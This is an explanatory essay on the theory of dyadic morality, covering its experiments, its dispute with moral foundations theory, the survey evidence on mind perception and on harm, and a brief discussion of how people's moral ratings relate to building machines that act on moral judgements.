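# Intentional harm to a vulnerable victim as a template for moral judgement, and what it means for modelling ethics in machines

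## Agents, victims and the question the theory answers

The theory of dyadic morality is a social psychology account of how people come to see an act as wrong. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues, who developed the theory, hold that people compare an act with a simple pattern in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim, and that the closer the act comes to that pattern, the worse it seems. The theory is called "dyadic" because the pattern involves two parties.

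Gray's laboratory has introduced the theory with a sentence containing an invented verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers can't know what the man did, and he may have given the girl a vaccination, but they tend to condemn him anyway. They read of a doer, an intention, a child and her tears, and fill in the act themselves. Psychologists call this kind of stored pattern a template. It lets people recognise a type of thing from a few of its features and supply the missing ones.

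Hester, Payne and Gray (2020) tested sentences like this in *Promiscuous condemnation*. They took 76 nonsense verbs from papers in linguistics and psychology, joined them to common first names at random, and asked 54 Americans online to sort each sentence quickly as "immoral" or "not immoral". Participants chose "immoral" 23.7 per cent of the time when John "pelled", and 52.2 per cent of the time when John pelled Mary. In a later experiment with 64 people, some sentences added Mary's reaction. Participants condemned the act in 67.9 per cent of cases if she cried, screamed or the like, in 38.7 per cent if the sentence left her reaction out, and in 17.3 per cent if she smiled or laughed. They also condemned acts described as deliberate 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for accidents. Mary is the only person acted on in all of the later experiment's sentences, so the number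 of people affected cannot explain these differences.

Hester and colleagues tested whether participants were only reporting that the sentences sounded unpleasant by asking some people whether the acts were "negative" and others whether they were "immoral". Participants judged accidents negative in 40.5 per cent of cases and immoral in 19.3 per cent, so the two words did not mean the same thing to them. Because the forced choice between two labels could also have hinted at the expected answer, the researchers ran further experiments that left morality out of the instructions and asked for ratings of John's character. These ratings moved in the same direction.

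A doubt that is harder to remove is that participants may have guessed that "pelled" was a hurtful verb and then judged that. Writers mention tears for a reason, so learning that Mary cried tells a reader something about what the word probably means. Gray's group would accept much of this, since a template is supposed to make people fill in the harm. In *The Immorality Bias*, a master's thesis with an earlier version of the experiments, Hester (2017) called intuitive moral judgement a heuristic, a mental short cut, that depends on the two-party template. Still, the results support only half of the theory. They suggest that a doer, an intention and a sufferer are enough to prompt condemnation, but they leave open whether people ever condemn without seeing a sufferer, which is what most of the argument is about.

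### Agents, patients and broken conventions

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) uses "moral judgement" to mean labelling a being as good or bad, or an act as right or wrong. It also takes two terms from philosophy. A moral agent is a being that can do good or evil, and so is open to praise and blame. A moral patient is a being that can benefit from good or suffer from evil, and so can be wronged. An adult human is usually both. A puppy is only a patient; people protect it from cruelty but do not accuse it of injustice. People see a corporation mainly as an agent, with responsibilities but few rights.

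Moral agency and vulnerability come in degrees. Gray and Wegner (2009) point out in *Moral typecasting* that an adult has more moral agency than a child and will more often have to answer for harm, while people usually see the child as more vulnerable. Both also depend on perception. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so people have to judge how much thought and feeling it has, which psychologists call mind perception. These judgements have differed between whole societies as well as between individuals. Medieval European courts, for example, put pigs on trial. For Gray and colleagues, a moral judgement requires only that the observer perceives a culprit and a sufferer, whether or not either is real.

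Plenty of behaviour breaks a rule without seeming immoral. Wearing pyjamas to school breaks a convention, but it becomes acceptable if the head teacher declares a pyjama day, whereas hitting a smaller child would be unacceptable even with the head teacher's permission. Developmental psychologists, notably Elliot Turiel, found that both children and adults make this distinction, and that they rely on the presence of a victim to make it. English speakers use "wrong" for both misspellings and murder, so a survey question about whether an act is "wrong" may collect judgements about manners or oddity as well as morals. This matters when the acts are strange.

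### Judging by resemblance

Gray's group uses a standard finding about concepts to explain how one pattern could cover theft, slander and murder. People rarely sort things by checking a definition, because most everyday concepts do not have one that works. Defining dogs as furry animals that bark, for example, would exclude basenjis, which do not bark, and hairless Chihuahuas. People instead compare a new case with a typical example, or prototype, and sort it by resemblance.

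Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015), in *The uncensored truth about morality*, use birds to explain this. The typical bird is small, has wings, eats seeds and flies. A sparrow fits this prototype better than an ostrich does, so people are quicker to call the sparrow a bird. The prototype also fills gaps in what people know, so someone who hears only that an unfamiliar animal is a bird will assume it can fly.

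Schein and colleagues treat "immoral" as a category of the same kind. In the typical immoral act, an agent who can think and plan harms a patient who can feel. A chief executive who kicks a baby fits this almost perfectly, while a baby who bites a chief executive reverses the roles and outrages nobody. Acts such as gossip or tax avoidance fall in between. They fit loosely, and people condemn them less and argue about them more. People should fill gaps here too, so someone who already regards an act as evil will tend to assume that it hurts somebody.

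The comparison with birds fails in one respect, as Schein and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone can check whether an ostrich flies, but it is much harder to settle whether a fetus feels pain, or whether a twelve-year-old who killed understood what she was doing. People who perceive these minds differently can keep disagreeing in good faith. The theory can therefore explain moral conflict without supposing that the two sides have different kinds of conscience. This also makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can often suggest that a participant saw some harm the researcher had overlooked.

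### The rival picture

Many psychologists doubt that a single pattern underlies all of morality. Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham proposed moral foundations theory, building on the anthropologist Richard Shweder's work on how moral concerns vary between cultures. They argue that evolution prepared people to react to several kinds of social problem, and that each culture builds its own morality out of those reactions. The foundations are usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, with liberty added later, and the theory's proponents are willing to revise the list. Harm falls under care and is one concern among several. On this view, someone may condemn flag-burning as disloyal or incest as impure without thinking of a victim, and may mention victims only when later asked for a reason. Niemi, Hartshorne and colleagues (2020) observe that most people agree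 in rejecting intentional harm and unfairness but differ a good deal over the "binding" values of loyalty, authority and purity. They credit the wider list with making sense of moral differences between peoples, but find it unclear how to reconcile that list with theories centred on intentional harm.

Both camps expect people everywhere to condemn murder, and both accept that moral judgement is usually quick and intuitive. They disagree about the order of events when someone condemns, say, a private sexual act between adults. Haidt and his colleagues think the condemnation can come first and the talk of harm later. Gray's group thinks that people see harm at once, and that loyalty and purity are kinds of values rather than separate mental mechanisms. Schein and colleagues boldly claim that "No one ever says 'It's harmless and wrong'", but the critics' best-known evidence consists of people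 who seem to say this.

### How the theory developed

The theory grew out of research on how people perceive minds. In 2007, Harvard psychologists surveyed more than 2,000 people online and found that people see other minds along two dimensions: agency, which covers planning and self-control, and experience, which covers feelings such as hunger, fear and pain (Harvard Gazette, *What does it mean to have a mind?*, 2007). Two years later, Gray and Wegner described moral typecasting, the tendency to see a being as either an agent or a patient but not strongly as both.

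In 2012, Gray, Young and Waytz combined these strands into a general theory that the "essence" of moral judgement is the perception of two minds, one intending and one suffering. Their paper was a target article, which a journal prints together with replies from other scholars. In several of the replies, scholars objected that the claims went beyond the evidence, and Gray's group later agreed.

Strickland, Fisher and Knobe (2012), in *Moral structure falls out of general event structure*, accepted that people understand moral events through an agent and a patient but traced this pattern to the way people understand events in general. "Mary kicked the ball" has a doer and a thing acted on, and nobody finds it immoral. If they are right, the two roles alone reveal little about morality in particular, and intention and suffering must be what set moral events apart. *The prototype model of blame*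 (2014) accommodates this by counting the two-part structure of language and causation among the sources of the moral template, alongside empathy and the importance of harm in evolution. It also draws on John Mikhail's earlier suggestion that people share a moral grammar in which intent plus cause plus harm equals wrong. Mikhail's formula reads like a rule, with conditions that an act either meets or fails, whereas an act can match a prototype partially.

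By 2018, Gray's group had replaced "essence" with a more guarded claim. Its long restatement of the theory that year described moral judgement as a combination of perceived harm, a broken norm and negative feeling. The group specified that harm is what the observer intuitively perceives, that it is a matter of degree, and that it can be physical, mental or spiritual. This version can accommodate far more of the world's moralities, but it makes harm a more elastic idea, and critics can fairly ask whether anything would fall outside it.

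The most recent work concerns who counts as a victim. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), which appeared online in March, reports twelve studies of "assumptions of vulnerability". Manne (2026), in an account for the University at Buffalo, explains these as beliefs about who is especially open to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. On this view, political opponents share a moral template but disagree about who the victim is.

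### How people judge and what is right

The theory of dyadic morality is a descriptive theory of how people make moral judgements, so evidence about people can support it or count against it. Whether an act is right or wrong is a normative question, which no survey can answer alone. Suppose a survey finds that nine in ten people condemn an act. Anyone who concludes from this that the act is wrong must also defend a further premise, such as that the majority is a good guide in such matters.

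The theory is easy to confuse with a familiar position in ethics. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer argued that the capacity to suffer gives a being its claim on our concern. Gray and colleagues make a psychological claim, that people grant moral standing to whatever they see as able to suffer, and those perceptions can be badly wrong. They cite an experiment in which participants who ate beef jerky afterwards credited cows with less of a mind than participants who ate cashews did. A descriptive theory should predict that shift, and theirs does, even though eating beef doesn't change how much cows can feel.

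The nonsense verbs raise the same problem. Hester and colleagues give the example of a man who walks behind a woman on a dark city street, most likely because he lives nearby. An observer who assumes the worst is probably mistaken and does the man an injustice. They add, in the observer's defence, that quick suspicion prepares bystanders to help when somebody really is in danger. The percentages do not settle the normative question of how many false accusations that readiness is worth.

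People who build machines face both questions, often in the same system. Software that forecasts which posts readers will find offensive needs only a descriptive answer, because it succeeds if it predicts the readers' reactions. For an assistant that has to decide whether to carry out a request, developers must also choose which judgements it should act on. Training can blur the two questions. Developers may collect people's ratings of right and wrong, fit a model to them, and then use the model's predictions to guide its behaviour. That last step is a moral decision, even if the developers never discussed it. Given the sentence about the man and the little girl, a model that predicts human raters well should answer "immoral", whereas a careful person would first ask what "gishing" means.

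## What the theory says and what would count against it

In its fullest statement of the theory, published in 2018, Gray's group compared moral judgement to a fire. Just as a fire needs heat, oxygen and fuel, condemnation needs a norm violation, negative feeling and perceived harm. A norm is an expectation about how people act or a rule about how they should act, and negative feeling includes anger and disgust. The comparison is loose because heat, oxygen and fuel are separate things, while the three parts of condemnation tend to occur together. Someone who watches a man slap a toddler sees a broken rule, gets angry and perceives harm all at once.

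The group therefore has to show that harm adds something to norm-breaking and negative feeling. Breaking a norm is not enough to make an act immoral, since giving a stranger a million dollars violates expectations but nobody condemns it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols suggested that moral rules are norms backed by strong negative feeling. Gray's group answers with an adult in a restaurant who spits in his own soup before eating it. He breaks a norm and disgusts people, and some of them will call it "wrong". But the group doubts that they see it the same way as theft, which would be wrong even if the management allowed it. Because the man hurts nobody, the group concludes that perceived harm separates a moral offence from a merely disgusting one.

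The soup example is only a thought experiment. If a survey found that many people do condemn the man morally, a defender of the theory could still cite the queasy diners at the next table as victims.

### What counts as harm

The theory of dyadic morality defines harm as damage that an intentional agent causes to a vulnerable patient. In ordinary English a landslide can harm a village, but under this definition it can't, because there is no agent. The group's example is a town whose water turns out to be poisonous thirty years after a mine closed. The residents are equally ill whether the arsenic occurs naturally or the mining company misbehaved, but the theory counts their illness as harm only if people blame the company.

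Observers perceive each part more or less strongly. The novelist Jonathan Safran Foer interviewed two turkey farmers. One saw cramped cages and seared beaks as a matter of economics, while the other thought his birds had rich mental lives and hated the idea of hurting them. The causal link can also be more or less clear. A company that raises the price of a life-saving drug looks worse than one that sells the drug to an intermediary, which then raises the price.

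Under the theory, people can judge an act wrong even if it causes no damage. David Pizarro and his co-authors objected in 2012 that the theory could not explain why people condemn recklessness, since most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. Gray's group replied that observers easily imagine the crash. That is a reasonable answer, but it broadens the theory's idea of harm to include anything an observer can imagine happening.

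The theory arranges acts on a scale. A chief executive kicking a baby is near the top. A one-year-old squashing an ant is near the bottom, because people see little capacity to plan in the child and little capacity to feel in the ant. A person meditating alone outdoors on a summer's day is lower still, because it is very hard to find an agent, a patient or any damage. The disputed acts lie in between. Some people see the performers in adult pornography as exploited, and others see them as adults making a living, but almost everyone sees the children in child pornography as victims. The theory predicts that condemnation rises with the agent's intention, the patient's suffering and the clarity of the link between the two, though the 2018 version gives no equation for combining these factors.

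### From harm to wrong and back again

Dyadic comparison is the step from seeing harm to judging an act wrong. It happens quickly and without deliberate thought. People can also learn that an act is wrong more directly, for instance when a parent says so without giving a reason. The group accepts this, but predicts that the lesson will last as an intuition only if the child comes to associate the act with harm.

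Dyadic completion is the reverse step. A person who already thinks an act is wrong tends to see a victim, and a person who sees suffering tends to look for a culprit. *The prototype model of blame* compares this to the way anyone who knows what a panda looks like sees one in a picture made of scattered black blotches. Its example of the search for a culprit is Hurricane Katrina. Some people blamed the federal emergency agency or President Bush, and some blamed a gay-pride parade due to take place days later. In a poll years afterwards, some Americans blamed President Obama for the government's poor response, although he took office after the storm. Dislike of Obama could explain that answer just as well, so the theory has to rest on experiments rather than anecdotes like these.

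Comparison and completion together form a loop, which the group illustrates with the history of attitudes to masturbation. People in the ancient world permitted it, and some thought it increased fertility and strength. Early in the eighteenth century an anonymous writer published *Onania*, a pamphlet on "The Heinous Sin of Self Pollution, and all its Frightful Consequences", which spread across several countries and set off a panic. According to the theory, readers who believed in the consequences began to think the act wrong. They were then readier to believe in further harms, which made the act seem worse. By 1890 Dr Kellogg, known for the breakfast cereal, was repeating the claim that masturbation had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox. The condemnation faded in the twentieth century, when research on sexual behaviour made the act seem normal and people began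 to worry about the harm that shame does.

This history fits the loop but cannot show where the loop started. The pamphlet's title names both the sin and its consequences, and Haidt's camp could say that readers already felt the act was a sin and welcomed the diseases as a reason to condemn it. The group does draw one testable prediction from the loop, which is that acts become immoral more easily than they stop being immoral, because people who lose one reason to see harm in an act will tend to find another.

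### One template and many values

Haidt once described the moral foundations as modules, or "little switches in the brain", each responding to its own kind of event. According to the theory of dyadic morality, no such switches exist. Gray's group regards "purity" and "loyalty" as labels, like "jazz" and "country" for kinds of music. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the group claimed to have "disconfirmed moral foundations theory on its own terms". Supporters of that theory have since settled for what they call "minimal" modularity, and Gray's group complains that no result could refute such a weak claim. Critics of dyadic morality likewise complain that no result could refute its claims about perceived harm.

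The theory allows people to hold any number of values, but predicts that they will treat a value as moral when they think violating it does harm. For example, a candidate who arrives late for a job interview is foolish, but a father who arrives late for his daughter's wedding has hurt someone. What people see as harmful depends on their beliefs about the world, so an outsider may see no harm where they do. The anthropologist Richard Shweder reported that Brahmans in India think it gravely immoral for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believe that the son's vegetarian diet frees his father's soul from the pollution of death, and that by eating chicken he condemns the soul to suffer.

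The group suggests that when people seem to care about a value for its own sake, they treat the value itself as something vulnerable. One of Shweder's informants said that a widow who eats "hot" food offends her husband's spirit and also loses her sanctity, which brings suffering on her. The group admitted in 2018 that nobody had tested this part of the theory, and proposed testing whether conservatives intuitively perceive harm when somebody violates "loyalty". The widow's case shows only that people can connect purity with harm.

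### Could any result refute it?

The theory can explain any answer a person gives when asked whether an act they condemn harms anyone. Suppose a man condemns flag-burning. If he says it harms someone, dyadic comparison explains his judgement. If he thought of the harm only after condemning the act, dyadic completion explains that. If he says it harms nobody, he may have perceived harm at first and then reasoned it away, since Gray's group holds that judging an act harmless takes effort.

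The circularity objection starts from the theory's definition of harm as whatever the observer perceives as harm. Judging an act wrong makes the observer perceive harm, so the two will go together whether or not perceived harm caused the judgement. Gray and Schein made the problem worse in *Two Minds vs Two Philosophies* (2012) by calling judgements of immorality "inextricably" tied to perceived suffering. Nobody can find out which one produces the other if the two can't be separated.

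Gray's group says the theory would fail if intuitive perceptions of harm had no causal link to intuitive judgements of immorality once researchers had controlled for norms and feelings. To keep "harmful" from becoming another word for "bad", the group wants researchers to ask separately about intention, damage and vulnerability, and to measure how unpleasant and how strange each act seems. It also recommends asking for quick answers and including acts that range from murder to jogging. The group describes the theory as a claim about a statistical tendency, so exceptions may exist, but they should be rare and unstable, and people should need effortful reasoning to maintain them.

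This reply answers part of the objection. Participants who rate harm and wrongness separately could in principle give unrelated ratings, so the theory could fail. But any causal link would satisfy the group's condition, including one that runs only from wrongness to harm, which is what Haidt's camp expects. A fair test has to change the perceived harm while holding the broken norm and the disgust constant, then see whether condemnation changes too. The experiments with nonsense verbs come close, but a decisive test would remove the perceived harm from an act that people already condemn.

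Researchers disagree about whether perceived harm or disgust better explains opposition to genetically modified food. Gray and Schein reported that perceived harm accounted for thirty times as much of the variation in moral condemnation as disgust did, and that harm mattered more even among "absolutists", who say they would oppose such food whatever its benefits. Inbar (2016) and his co-authors replied that Gray and Schein had treated all opposition as moral. When they compared absolutists with other opponents, disgust had 2.7 times the weight of perceived risk in distinguishing the groups, although risk still made a difference. Neither side changed anyone's perceptions, so neither can establish causation. Risk is also not quite harm in the theory's sense, because a product can be risky without anyone intending damage. But the ranking of harm and disgust reversed when the researchers changed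 the comparison, so anyone testing the theory should choose the comparison before looking at the data.

### Vagueness and overreach

The commentators of 2012 found the word "essence" easier to criticise. Gray and colleagues had illustrated it with Picasso's drawings of a bull, stripped down to about a dozen lines. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected that "essence" doesn't describe a psychological process or structure, and is vaguer even than "prototype" or "schema". Bauman, Wisneski and Skitka (2012), in *Cubist Consequentialism*, were friendlier and called the agent and patient a useful tool for organising the psychological processes that often operate in moral judgement, which is a much weaker claim than calling them its essence.

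Later versions of the theory rely on a prototype instead. This is an improvement because research on concepts provides ways to test claims about prototypes. For instance, typical members of a category should come to mind first, and people should sort them fastest.

The charge that the theory overreaches has lasted longer. The target article of 2012 claimed that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm". Soon afterwards, Gray, Waytz and Young (2012), in *The Moral Dyad*, defended this ambition by noting that scientists often look for unity beneath variety, as Darwin did with species. A later critic, writing for SPSP, doubted the Gray group's claim that its theory was simpler than moral foundations theory, fitted recent experiments better and was more open to cultural differences. The critic thought that these virtues seldom go together, and compared the claim to Volkswagen's diesel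 engines, which behaved differently during emissions tests.

Roger Paxton made the objection more concrete in *Morals and harm* (2016), a letter to The Psychologist. Gray's group had written that debates about abortion depend on whether a fetus can feel pain. Paxton answered that they are mostly about principles, such as the rights of the woman against those of the fetus, or the sanctity of life. He added that explaining one Hindu food rule by harm does not explain every rule of spiritual purity, and that a focus on harm to individuals reflects Western liberal assumptions that most of the world does not share. The theory can answer some of this, since it lets souls, groups and gods fill roles in the template. It has more trouble with abortion, because someone who thinks that a fetus has a right to life, and would think so even if it felt nothing, is not obviously making a judgement about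 suffering. Gray's group can say that death is damage too, but then vulnerability has to mean more than the capacity to feel.

Gray's group agrees that its claim about other cultures is its least tested. Emma Buchtel and colleagues found that Chinese participants rated refusing an elderly person a seat on the bus as more immoral than murdering that person. Gray's group suspects that the question measured politeness, and this may well be right, since the English word "wrong" is similarly ambiguous. But the group needs a way to tell morality from manners that does not depend on harm, or it could dismiss any inconvenient judgement as manners.

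### A prototype or a list of conditions?

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, agree with Gray's group that moral judgement is a kind of sorting but disagree about how people sort. They compare moral categories to the category "things to pack into a suitcase". A toothbrush and a spare shirt have little in common until somebody needs to pack, and frequent travellers learn to list such things quickly. McHugh and colleagues think that people learn "morally wrong" in a similar way, by repeatedly encountering acts with that label in particular settings. On their account, murder is a typical wrong because people have so often and consistently heard others call it wrong.

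McHugh and colleagues accuse Gray's group of making two incompatible claims. The group appeals to prototypes, which have no fixed conditions for membership, but it also identifies moral situations as those in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable patient. McHugh and colleagues read this as a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. One person who sincerely condemns an act without perceiving a victim would refute such a list, but not a prototype, since an act could lack a victim and still belong to the category.

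Seven years earlier, *The prototype model of blame* had already argued against strict rules, since a rule that requires flight would exclude penguins from the birds. On this view, intention, damage and vulnerability would be features that make an act a better example of wrongdoing, and the objection that the theory keeps a fixed list would be much weaker. But if a prototype admits birds that cannot fly, it should also admit a few wrongs without perceived harm, which is a problem for Gray's group. In 2018 the group asked "Are there harmless wrongs?" in a heading and answered "No", then conceded in the text that they are possible but should be rare. The prototype alone does not justify even that softer claim. The group also needs dyadic completion to supply a victim in nearly every case where one seems to be missing.

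McHugh and colleagues tried to count the exceptions. In three studies, 723 participants judged a story about consensual incest, gave their reasons and then answered questions about harm. If the theory is right, those who condemned the act should perceive harm in it and the rest should not. When the researchers counted everyone who endorsed harm as a reason on the questionnaire as perceiving it, 17 per cent of participants did not fit this pattern. When they counted only those who had mentioned harm themselves, 55 per cent did not fit. The true figure probably lies in between, because people readily agree with a reason they are offered and don't always mention everything they perceive. The 17 per cent also includes people who endorsed harm but did not condemn the act. Fewer than one participant in ten condemned it without endorsing harm, which Gray's group might call rare.

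McHugh and colleagues also asked 613 participants about two people who do something that could harm either of them. Only half rated the behaviour as wrong, which the researchers take as evidence of "wrongless harms". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question includes neither an intention to hurt nor a vulnerable victim, and the theory's definition of harm requires both.

Their point about typicality is harder to answer. Gray's group treats the most severe acts as the best examples of immorality, so murder will look typical whether people are responding to the template or to how bad murder is. McHugh and colleagues propose to hold severity constant and test whether people's experience of hearing an act condemned predicts how typical it seems. They have not yet run that test and admit it will be difficult, partly because nobody can recover a person's whole history of moral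 learning.

### Results that would count against the theory

Each of these results would count against a different part of the theory, but only if researchers choose their measures of harm in advance.

1. Many people condemn an act as immoral, answering quickly, while reporting no victim and no damage, and they give the same answers when asked again. This would undermine the claim that harmless wrongs are rare and unstable.
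2. An experiment lowers the harm that people perceive in an act, leaves the broken norm and the bad feeling as they were, and finds that condemnation stays the same. This would be the most damaging result, because it would show that comparison does not work as the theory describes.
3. Judging an act wrong makes people perceive harm, but perceiving harm does not make them judge it wrong. Completion would survive, and Haidt's account of the order of events would be right.
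4. People clearly see an intentional agent damage a vulnerable patient they care about, with no excuse such as self-defence, and still find nothing wrong.
5. Judgements about purity or loyalty respond to different causes from judgements about cruelty, even when the acts are equally severe and equally strange. This would support separate mental mechanisms.
6. Among equally severe acts, those that people have most often heard condemned seem the most typical wrongs, and perceived harm makes no further difference. This would favour McHugh and colleagues.

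## Survey ratings of minds, harm and wrongness

The dyadic template needs one being that can intend and another that can suffer, so people can use it only if they tell those two capacities apart. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used the Harvard survey of other minds to test whether they do. The survey drew 2,399 completed questionnaires from 2,040 people. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that people see minds on a single scale, from no mind to a great deal of mind.

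### Two dimensions of mind

Respondents compared 13 characters: a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God, a sociable robot called Kismet, and themselves. In each questionnaire, they answered one question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities, and six were about personal judgements, such as which character the respondent liked more.

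The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found two dimensions, experience and agency. Eleven capacities, including joy and embarrassment, belonged to experience, and the other seven, including memory and telling right from wrong, belonged to agency. Respondents saw God as having a lot of agency and little experience.

Agency and experience were related to different moral judgements. When respondents chose which of two characters deserved more punishment for causing a death, their choices correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.) When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, their choices correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. This matches the theory's division between moral agents and moral patients.

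These correlations are less secure than they look. Gray and colleagues calculated them across the 13 characters, not the 2,040 respondents, so one unusual character, such as God, could shift them noticeably. The question about harming measures reluctance to harm a being, not belief that it has rights, but the 2012 target article by Gray and colleagues treats it as evidence about rights. The descriptions may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that the dog was a "beloved member of the Graham family", while the frog's description mentioned ponds. The respondents were mostly white, Christian and female, with an average age of 30.

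Before the researchers separated the two dimensions, a single factor accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the characters' ratings, and the second factor added only 8 per cent. These figures matter for the later dispute about harm and purity. The researchers could have given a simpler account with one dimension, but they kept the second, which helped to separate punishment from protection.

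Later researchers have found more than two groups of capacities. According to The Stanford Daily's *Psychologists explore how people conceive of human experience*, a Stanford team that included Kara Weisman questioned more than 1,000 people and found three, which it called body, heart and mind. The groups appeared whether participants judged beings one at a time or compared them. If people separate bodily sensations from emotions, the theory's "able to suffer" may combine both, and an observer could think that a being feels pain but not humiliation.

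### Rating acts for harm and wrongness

Surveys of minds show who can fill the roles of agent and victim, but researchers have to ask about acts to find out whether harm matters to moral judgement. In their post for SPSP, Gray and Chelsea Schein cite a correlation of 0.87 between concerns about harm and concerns about purity, and say that measurement specialists would question whether two things so closely related are distinct. They also cite their 2015 comparison of liberals and conservatives, which found statistically significant differences in only 12 per cent of analyses. Those differences were all small.

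They argue that earlier surveys exaggerated the political divide through their choice of questions. Conservatives will seem to care more about purity if researchers define it as avoiding blasphemy and sexual permissiveness, but liberals will if the questions concern organic food and vaccines. This is a good criticism, but the choice of questions can also hide a political difference, and their own figure of 12 per cent depends on which analyses they decided to run.

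The sociologist Restrepo Ochoa (2022), in *Three Papers on Beliefs*, tried to measure the template. He used dictionaries in which people have rated words from good to bad, powerful to weak, and lively to quiet. Babies, for instance, are rated very good, very weak and somewhat lively. He wrote 25 acts in a simple form, such as a teacher hitting a lazy student, with five for each of the five moral foundations. He asked 194 people how immoral, harmful and unexpected each act was.

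Acts that people rated as more harmful tended to seem more immoral. Three features of the wording best predicted how immoral an act seemed: how bad the behaviour was, how powerful it was, and how weak its target was. From these, Restrepo Ochoa worked out that the most typical wrong he could express with his materials was "A person kills a child." Adding participants' politics to the model barely improved its predictions, which fits the idea that liberals and conservatives share a template.

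He then had another 184 people sort the same acts as quickly as they could. They were fast with acts very close to the killing of a child and with acts very far from it, and slowest with those in between. The pattern was clearer for one of the two judgements than for the other, and in his discussion he claims it only for sorting acts as harmful. Almost any theory would also predict this pattern, because people take longer over borderline cases whatever makes them borderline.

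To test the template outside the laboratory, Restrepo Ochoa took thousands of short descriptions of events from articles on the news sites Vox and Breitbart and checked whether words of moral condemnation appeared within fifty words of each. In Vox, the probability of finding such words was about 0.75 for events unusually close to the template and 0.5 for events unusually far from it. The difference was slightly smaller in Breitbart.

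Restrepo Ochoa's results support the part of the theory about vulnerable victims better than the rest. The finding that an act seems worse when its target is weaker is more informative than the finding that people condemn behaviour described with bad-sounding words, which is hardly surprising. However, none of the three features measures intention, so half of the template is untested. Restrepo Ochoa also acknowledges that nearly all the acts he studied were at least somewhat immoral, which makes it hard to say what separates wrongs from innocent acts.

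Participants rated the purity acts as very harmful, although the wording of these acts put them far from the template. Restrepo Ochoa concludes that each camp is partly right, because people do see harm in these acts but the template he measured cannot explain why. Moral foundations could therefore still help explain the ratings, though his measure may have missed victims, such as a soul or a family, that the descriptions of the acts do not mention.

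### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation of 0.87 sounds as if it should settle whether harm and purity are one concern or two, but an invented example shows why it can't. Suppose that people have two separate moral reactions, one to harm and one to impurity, and that the wrongness of an act is the average of the two. Seven acts might then receive these ratings on a seven-point scale:

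| Act | Harm | Impurity | Wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

In this example, harm and impurity each have exactly half the influence on wrongness, and they correlate at 0.89, slightly above the figure that Gray and Schein cite. Either one on its own accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in wrongness, so a researcher who looked only at harm might wrongly conclude that nothing else matters.

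A researcher can distinguish the two reactions only when an act provokes one much more strongly than the other. If an eighth act has a harm rating of 1 and an impurity rating of 7, the rule gives it a wrongness of 4, but a straight line fitted to the harm ratings of the first seven acts would predict about 1.2. One unusual act is therefore more informative than another hundred ordinary ones, which is why the two camps argue so much about strange cases.

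The example doesn't prove that people have two reactions. People who reacted only to harm, and called an act impure mostly because it seemed harmful, could give very similar ratings. But Gray and his co-authors accepted two dimensions of mind even though a single factor explained 88 per cent of the variation. By that standard, a correlation of 0.87 is no reason to stop at one moral concern. The important question is whether harm and impurity have different causes or effects.

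Asking similar questions on similar scales also inflates correlations. Someone who dislikes an act may give it a high rating for harm, impurity and wrongness without thinking much about the differences. Suppose this general dislike accounts for half the variation in each of two ratings, and the other halves are unrelated. The ratings will correlate at 0.5 even though neither judgement affects the other. Averaging over many people often raises the correlation, because their individual disagreements cancel out.

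When researchers ask about several concerns at once, concerns other than harm also predict moral judgement. Americans' condemnation of social distancing breaches during the Covid-19 pandemic was more closely related to perceived harm than to perceived impurity, but impurity still predicted some condemnation that harm did not. In samples from the United States and Greece, ratings of injustice predicted wrongness better than ratings of pain and suffering did, and impurity and disrespect for authority also helped predict it.

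Gray's group can reply that ordinary people see injustice as a form of harm. But harm would then include fairness by definition, and the group could no longer claim that harm had outperformed fairness as a separate predictor. The pluralists' case has a statistical problem too, because no questionnaire measures perceived harm perfectly. A rating of impurity may improve a prediction only because it picks up some of the harm that the harm question missed.

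### Which arguments persuade whom

If the foundations are only labels for harm, arguments from loyalty and arguments from care should persuade the same kinds of people, unless those people disagree about what is harmful. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested this with 375 Americans in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. Like other researchers in the moral foundations tradition, they call care and fairness "individualising" concerns, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" ones.

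On the standard moral foundations questionnaire, scored from 0 to 5, liberal participants averaged 3.7 for the individualising concerns and 1.8 for the binding ones, while conservatives averaged 3.2 and 2.9. This political gap is much larger than Gray and Schein's 12 per cent suggests, but they criticise the choice of questions in questionnaires of this kind.

For the experiment, participants rated their agreement with nine positions, from −100 to 100, and rated them again about a week later. Before the second rating, a third of the participants read binding arguments, a third read individualising arguments, and the rest read nothing. The binding argument against pornography, for instance, called it indecent and sinful, while the individualising argument said that the business exploits women. The average changes in agreement were:

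| | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualising arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

Individualising arguments therefore changed opinions in both groups, while binding arguments changed only the conservatives' opinions. Participants whose questionnaire scores showed more concern for binding values also responded more to binding arguments, even after Jansson and Strimling took political ideology into account. But participants filled in the questionnaire last, after reading the arguments and rating the positions again, so their scores were not a forecast of who would change their mind. Average scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, which suggests that the arguments had not altered them much.

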